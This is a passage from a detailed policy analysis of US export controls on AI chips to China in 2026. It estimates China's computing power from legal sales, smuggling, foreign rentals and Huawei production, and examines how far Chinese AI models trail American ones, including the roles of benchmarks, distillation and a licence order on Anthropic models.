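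The ratios also compare whole countries, although individual developers train the models. Suppose five American companies shared their country's chips equally and China gave all of its chips to a single developer. A national advantage of 31 times would shrink to 6.2 times for each American company, equivalent to a lead of 1.3 years. This case is extreme because China also has several developers, but it shows that a government could offset part of a national shortage by concentrating its chips in one company.

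The count also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even a perfect count would not determine the capability lag, the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one, because developers can also catch up by copying or by using their chips more efficiently.

### What happened in 2026

Washington never approved Blackwell sales to China. It allowed H200 sales in January 2026, but China bought far less than either report had assumed. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, which was $107.6 billion according to Barkha Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). The share had been under 1 per cent in the previous quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000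 AI Chips To China* (2026). In the October report's most cautious B30A scenario, China provides 22 to 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these Hopper shipments.

**The main error was to assume that China would accept whatever it was allowed to buy.** Adamson and colleagues expected Beijing's restrictions on American chips to be short-lived, because Huawei could not meet demand. Khan and colleagues expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, and they seem to have been right that the companies wanted them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Vishal Mathur, 2026) reports that in the six months to May 2026, suppliers requested permission to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, nearly four times as many as Washington approved. But the Chinese government let few in. The first H200s arrived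 only in August, under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The 600,000 figure may be too high. At $40,000 each, the low end of the H200 prices that Adamson and colleagues cite, the chips would cost $24 billion, ten times Nvidia's reported Hopper sales to China for the quarter, though Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales yet.

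The projection would hardly change if 100,000 H200s reached mainland China in 2026. Adding them to Adamson and colleagues' estimates for smuggling and domestic production lowers the American advantage from 11.7 to 11.0, equivalent to about two weeks. Smuggling and Chinese production would have a much larger effect.

Chinese production may have been higher than projected. If the 572,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were all 910Cs, they would be equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. The two forecasts behind the projection imply the equivalent of 235,000 and 610,000 H100s for the whole year. But the shipments probably included other models, and some may have contained processors that Huawei had stockpiled from Taiwan, so they are an uncertain measure of Chinese production.

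The forecast of American supply looks more accurate. Adamson and colleagues expected Nvidia's output, measured in computing power, to rise by 88 per cent in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 110 per cent higher than a year earlier. Revenue also depends on prices and sales of networking equipment, but there is no sign that the forecast greatly overestimated growth.

China's refusal weakens the arguments both for and against sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, argued that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sales this small could not do that to any great extent, or greatly erode the American lead. That could change quickly if Beijing relaxed its limits, since 600,000 H200s would provide nearly as much computing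 power as a full year of Chinese production in the projection.

### Selling chips to hold a fixed advantage

As a compromise between a ban and unlimited sales, the United States could sell China just enough chips to keep its own advantage in computing power at a chosen level. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed an early version of this policy in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wanted to limit sales to chips only slightly better than the best China could make at commercial scale, and to keep China's total computing power, from its own chips and American ones, below 10 per cent of America's. He warned that without the second limit, China could build up its computing power from large numbers of weaker chips.

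In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose a similar plan that would match exports to the performance of China's latest widely available chips and aim for an American advantage of about 8 or 9 to one. They estimate the current advantage at between 9 and 12 to one. They also estimate that the existing cap of half of American shipments could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. They argue that their plan would let American companies compete with Huawei in China without letting Chinese developers benefit from faster American progress in chip design.

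Moolenaar's bill of April 2026, the SCALE Act, would allow exports of chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of China's best mass-produced ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*. This would probably exclude the H200, which Khan and colleagues rate at about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. But the bill appears to drop the limit on total computing power, which guards against exports of large numbers of weaker chips.

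A limit on total computing power is hard to apply in practice because China's supply is hard to measure. On Adamson and colleagues' figures, a limit of nine to one on computing power added in 2026 would allow China about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Domestic production and smuggling would already supply 1.7 million, leaving 500,000 for legal sales. If Chinese production were twice as high as estimated, there would be no room for legal sales. Errors of this size are plausible. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. They also warn that if officials rely on an annual estimate, one mistake could lead them to approve or block a whole year's orders, and exported chips stay in use for years.

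The exact target matters less than one might expect from these errors. If computing power grows 4.2 times a year, reducing the US advantage from ten to one to eight to one shortens its lead by about two months. The same ratio gives a longer lead when growth is slower. An advantage of nine to one equals a lead of 1.5 years at 4.2 times yearly growth and 2 years at 3 times.

Khan and colleagues' reasoning leads to a more basic objection. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American sales add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Beijing can also reserve customers for domestic producers by restricting American chips, as it has done in critical infrastructure. The United States would then give up part of its advantage without slowing China's chip industry. Phillips-Robins and Tan take the administration's decision to export as given, so their plan is better understood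 as a way to limit the harm from sales than as an argument for sales over a ban.

In 2026, Beijing limited imports of the H200 even though it was better than any Chinese chip, so Beijing has even less reason to accept American chips that only match its own.

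## How many advanced chips Chinese developers have

There is no official count of China's advanced chips that outsiders can check, so analysts estimate the number from several kinds of records. To project how much computing power American sales would add, Adamson and colleagues first had to guess how much China already got from smugglers and its own factories.

Company accounts are the most reliable source. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Epoch estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Accounts don't show what happens to a chip after its first sale. Customs records show servers crossing borders, if traders declare them correctly. Indictments and press investigations sometimes give exact quantities, but only for schemes that have been discovered. Analysts can also estimate how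 much work Chinese AI systems do and calculate how many chips that would take.

Analysts usually express their estimates in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but this can be misleading. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' questions, and China bought about 1.5 million H20s. Huawei's 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, but it is unclear how much of that speed it delivers in practice.

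### Five per cent and an eighth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent. China's share has fallen over time because American companies have bought chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that the share held by the five largest American cloud and data-centre companies rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent by the end of 2025.

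Aqib Zakaria estimated a much larger share in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. The estimate covers every chip that Chinese companies could use, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
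| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Zakaria compares this total with Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide and calls it about an eighth. The share is 14 per cent, or closer to a seventh.

Almost all of the difference between the two shares comes from what they count. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled and rented chips. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch also tracks only five chip designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. Without smuggled and rented chips and about 204,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei's domestic rivals, Zakaria's total falls to 1.16 million, or 5.8 per cent of the world's. This agreement with Epoch's share doesn't confirm either figure, because Zakaria took many of his numbers from Epoch.

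The larger share is less certain but more useful for judging what Chinese developers can build. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Ownership matters more for judging how secure China's supply is, since the chips' owner or a new American rule can cut off access to rented chips.

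Other researchers count chips by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. Zakaria's figures for chips inside China come to 9 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only large AI computing clusters and reports that 75 per cent of their performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

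The apparent American lead varies by more than half a year depending on which count is used. The table below converts each ratio into time using the same method as the projections, assuming that computing power for frontier training grows 4.2-fold a year.

| Count | US advantage | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, 2025 | 5 to 1 | 1.1 years |
| Chips by location, since 2022 | 7 to 1 | 1.4 years |
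| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (five largest American owners only) | 13 to 1 | 1.8 years |

Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Working backwards from demand

A day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached almost the same total by a different method. Nick Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and similar work use the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. If installed chips are in use 55 per cent of the time, China needs the equivalent of about 431,000 H100s.

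Training adds another 128,000 chips. Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised the figure by half because he suspects under-reporting, and scaled it up to 298 million hours a year for all Chinese developers. Each chip supplies about 2,300 hours a year if training clusters run for four months at 80 per cent of capacity.

These two numbers give a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino reached 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, and that the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve.

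That last step multiplies the answer by five, and there is little data behind it. Corvino's own range of 10 to 30 per cent gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, and 40 per cent would give 1.4 million. It would also be odd for companies that are short of chips to leave four-fifths of them idle. Corvino and Zakaria didn't compare numbers until both had finished, but the final assumption could vary so much that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

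As another check, a reader of ChinaTalk cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if he meant 8-bit. The larger number is close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

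### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power inside China and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch estimates total smuggling from both the export and import ends of the trade. The export estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch lowers this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that authorities and journalists have found a quarter of all diversion. This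 method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers and gets a median of 700,000. The final estimate averages the two methods, with more weight on the export end.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the detection rate. If every allegation were true, the 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. Epoch considers both rates plausible.

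Two cases also account for 89 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The American government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. If the missing chips turn out to be elsewhere in Southeast Asia, the export-end estimate would fall considerably.

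Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same assumptions. Adamson and colleagues took their figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's work in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Grunewald and Fist gave a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria started from the same 140,000 figure, and Epoch borrowed Grunewald and Fist's method of counting dealers.

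Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, and much of the growth in computing power came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. Adamson and colleagues assumed in their projection that smuggling would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. With no legal sales, the United States would gain 11 or 12 times as much computing power as China that year under this assumption, but about 17 times as much if smuggling stayed at 480,000.

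Trade statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers may have contained no restricted chips, and some may already appear in Epoch's list of cases. Two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as importers usually recording where goods were made while exporters record where they are going next.

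Physical finds show that smuggling happens but provide little evidence of its scale. A server rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in late 2026. Its manufacturer had shipped it legally to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in October. Their value is 0.4 per cent of the gap in the trade records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that searches public records for diverted chips, says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

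### Chips rented abroad

Zakaria's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents makes renting the largest item in his count, and he calls it "the mother of all uncertainties".

He started with data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Few of these sites have a confirmed chip count, so he estimated a range for most of them. He added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is largely a guess, because cloud companies don't have to publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones, none would say.

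The total also goes out of date quickly because a few sites are so large. Grunewald expected the biggest ByteDance and Oracle cluster to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 850,000 H100-equivalents by the chips' export ratings, or a little over 600,000 by their 8-bit speed. Even the lower figure would be more than half of Zakaria's estimate for all rented chips.

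The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, though Zakaria suspects it does. During training, nearly all the traffic passes between chips in the same data centre, and the developer mainly sends code and data beforehand. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### A forecast for 2026

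Grunewald also forecast how much computing power China would acquire in 2026, excluding rented chips. His median was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Measured by export rating, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. He expected about 60 per cent to come from legal H200 imports and 25 per cent from Huawei's domestic production. The remaining 15 per cent would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

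His H200 share works out to roughly 650,000 chips. This is close to the 600,000 that Reuters reported were waiting in Hong Kong in November, but Beijing let in only a small fraction of them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Without any H200s, the forecast drops to about 440,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Grunewald's range.

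Huawei probably made up part of the difference. Grunewald's forecast implies that Huawei would produce about 270,000 H100-equivalents domestically over the whole year, but it may have shipped 430,000 in the first half alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That would be at most about 600,000 H100-equivalents if Nvidia's output matches Adamson and colleagues' forecast. China's total for the year could therefore fall within Grunewald's range, with Huawei rather than Nvidia supplying most of it.

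### What the November rule could remove

If the remote-access rule ended all renting abroad, Chinese developers would lose about 36 per cent of Zakaria's total and have 1.8 million H100-equivalents left. The actual loss will be smaller because the rule does not cover, among other things, data centres in the United States or commercial recommendation systems. Corvino thinks these systems need only 30,000 H100-equivalents in China, but they may account for much more of what ByteDance rents abroad. Companies that use the exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), so American officials may soon have better figures than anyone has published.

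The rule is otherwise broad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it covers renting through an intermediary and can apply to chips that are already installed if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

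The effect should appear first in shipments. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause could reduce smuggling as well as renting, since many known smuggling cases run through the region. Rentals may hold steady or rise until the grace period for existing data centres ends in February 2027, as Chinese developers hurry to finish training runs. Models take months to train and release, so any effect on their quality is unlikely to show before the second half of 2027.

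### How much computing power the controls denied

Estimating how much computing power the controls denied China requires a guess at what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Those companies accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. If they had bought the same share of the computing power in Epoch's worldwide total, excluding Huawei's chips and Google's (which Google mostly keeps), the total would have been about 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They legally bought 460,000, so on this assumption the controls blocked about 3.5 million. On Zakaria's figures, smuggling and renting made up 1.5 million of that shortfall, or roughly 40 per cent.

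The 26 per cent may be too high, because American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022 and Chinese companies might not have kept pace. With a share of 15 per cent, the controls would have blocked only 1.8 million, and smuggling and renting would have replaced about four-fifths of that. The size of the leaks is just as uncertain. The low ends of Zakaria's ranges for smuggling and renting add up to 800,000, and the high ends to 3.1 million. The high total would offset nearly all of the larger estimate of what the controls blocked.

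This calculation probably overstates the leaks somewhat, because Chinese companies with foreign users would have rented some chips abroad anyway. It also leaves out any increase in Chinese chip production that the controls caused, which would reduce the net loss. The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, but the shortfall could be from a few hundred thousand to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents.

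## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that held the top score in that time was American. Seven months is surprisingly short given how few chips China has. At the growth rate in the earlier projections, a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of about 19 months.

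### How researchers measure a lag

The simplest method is to measure how long a follower takes to reach the same test score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, does this for 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. On most benchmarks, it sets a threshold every 5 percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 passed on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

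This kind of lag measures how long ago American developers reached the level of today's best Chinese model, not how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows a method from school examinations. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

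p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

The estimated lag of a Chinese model can change by months depending on which American model it is compared with. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The previous American leader, GPT-5, scored 150 and was more than eight months old. Kimi's lag was therefore five months if measured from the first American model to exceed its score, or more than eight if measured from the last American leader it had matched.

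The same ambiguity affects Epoch's best-known figure. Epoch AI (2026) finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It puts the average gap in scores at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

### The measures from 2026

Other measures use different models and tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on cyber attacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) bases its calculation on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The newest figures are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

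| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight models, general index | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
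| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Ahmed, November | Chinese models generally | up to 9 |

Many of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. This matters little, because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. When *How far behind are open models* counted only Chinese models, its results were nearly the same from July 2024 onwards.

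It is less clear whether the lag is growing. UK AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the general lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models has barely changed from the three months it reported in October 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap. Because the methods disagree this much, a change of a month or two is weak evidence of a trend.

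Scores are even harder to compare than lags. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed reported index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but both figures could be accurate, because two models that score close to 100 per cent on an easy test can differ only slightly.

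### What distorts the measurements

The choice of benchmarks has the largest effect. SPAR (2026), an analysis of 447 models, finds that the gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold from one metric to another. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's tests suggested eight. The scores show why:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
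|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Translating software between languages (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cyber attack exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't distinguish between them. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. It still had to decide how to weight them, and including more mathematics would have shortened the estimated lag.

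Developers can also inflate a model's scores by training it on published test questions, sometimes by accident, or on very similar tasks. This is harder with private questions, and on those the lag is almost twice as long. Developers everywhere do some of this. SPAR finds that the scores companies report for their own models average 5 percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

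Some errors make the lag look too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions in one supposedly private mathematics benchmark. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

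CAISI compares only publicly released models. If an American company uses a stronger model internally for several months before releasing it, the true lag is longer than the measured one by about that much. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they want attention from foreign users.

Kimi K3 illustrates most of these problems. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, only a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that Kimi K3's benchmark scores, taken at face value, put it level with the American leaders, but doubts that it had caught up. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on cyber tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) summarise the results in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Kimi K3 never gained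 full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders.

The gap may be smaller for ordinary office work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic made its money. A lag of four months on common tasks and eight months or more on the hardest ones would fit most of this evidence.

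### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Computing power that grows 4.2-fold a year grows 2.3-fold in seven months. If China has a tenth of the American total, something must compensate for the remaining factor of about four.

Lennart Heim argues that chip controls affect a country's whole AI industry before they affect any single model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. Likewise, a country short of chips can train a competitive model by giving it priority, but it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

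Epoch's estimates of training compute support the argument indirectly. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023 and about a ninth to a twelfth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Chinese developers are not matching American training runs. But at 40 per cent of peak speed, about 21,000 H100s could perform a run of GPT-5's size in ninety days. That is less than 1 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's count. China has enough chips for such a run, so the shortage probably limits the other work needed to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

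Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they did not on Epoch's index. He may still be right that export controls will matter more as training runs grow. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would require more power and engineering.

A second explanation is that better methods spread quickly. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own within months. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho doubts that this helps China much, because American developers can copy Chinese methods too. If both sides become equally efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

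When everyone adopts better methods at once, the ratio between the leader's and the follower's computing power stays the same, but it amounts to a shorter lag. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. The leader's effective computing power then grows 12.6-fold a year (4.2 from added compute × 3 from methods), and a tenfold gap equals a lag of 11 months instead of 19. If the follower learned of each method six months late, the lag would be between 13 and 14 months.

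The third explanation is that China has more compute than official sales suggest. If smuggled and rented chips are included, as in Zakaria's count, the American advantage is only about five to one, although some of the rented chips are in American data centres and so are counted for both countries. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a front company, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so the chips probably contribute less to training than their speed implies.

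Copying through distillation could save even more compute. The table adds these explanations one at a time, assuming that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three.

| Assumptions | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| Tenfold compute gap, methods never improve | 19 months |
| The same gap, but shared methods improve threefold a year | 11 months |
| As above, with smuggled and rented chips narrowing the gap to fivefold | 8 months |
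| As above, with a threefold saving from distillation | 2 months |

Together, the explanations predict a shorter lag than anyone has measured, so at least one of them must be weaker than the table assumes. Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look better than they are. Shared methods and leaks are enough to explain a true lag of nine months without much contribution from distillation, but they could not explain a lag of four months on their own.

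### How much distillation could explain

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on the outputs of its model Claude. Ahmed reports that the Chinese labs deny the accusation and that American developers have since strengthened their defences.

Ho estimates that distillation may cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. His evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, a partly distilled American model, outperformed the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training data, but its developers had also made other improvements. He cites an estimate that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

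If distillation does save a factor of three, it would shorten the expected lag by nine months with no improvement in methods, or by five months if methods improve threefold a year. The simplest prediction and Epoch's average differ by about 12 months, so distillation could account for between two-fifths and three-quarters of that gap. The factor of three is a guess, so the true share could be much lower.

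Distillation also has limits that fit the test results. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a slightly smaller model, the copy scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against 97 for the original, but only 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 72. A developer still needs to train a model by trial and error to make it good at long tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. American models often refuse to write attacks, which would leave a copier with few examples to learn from. A clearer test would be whether the lag grows after American developers block copying. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months could be an early sign, but he also mentions the tighter rules on renting chips and better American hardware, and it is too soon to separate these effects.

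### The licence requirement for two Anthropic models

Developers can distil only models that they can use, so a government could also slow copying by restricting access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order, and so does *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which confirms what Mills reported. The stated concern was that users might get around the models' safeguards against cyber attacks, not that rivals might copy the models.

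The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, too soon for the ban to have noticeably affected Chinese training.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. It must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser fear a slower effect, in which foreign customers stop trusting American suppliers and switch to Chinese open-weight models. They report that such models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent among its most-used models. Almost all of that rise came before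 the order, and most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, so the figure is weak evidence about whether customers trust American suppliers.

If the US government kept the best American models off the market, that would also distort the measured lag. Chinese models would be compared only with the American models still on sale, so they would appear to catch up even if the real gap had grown.

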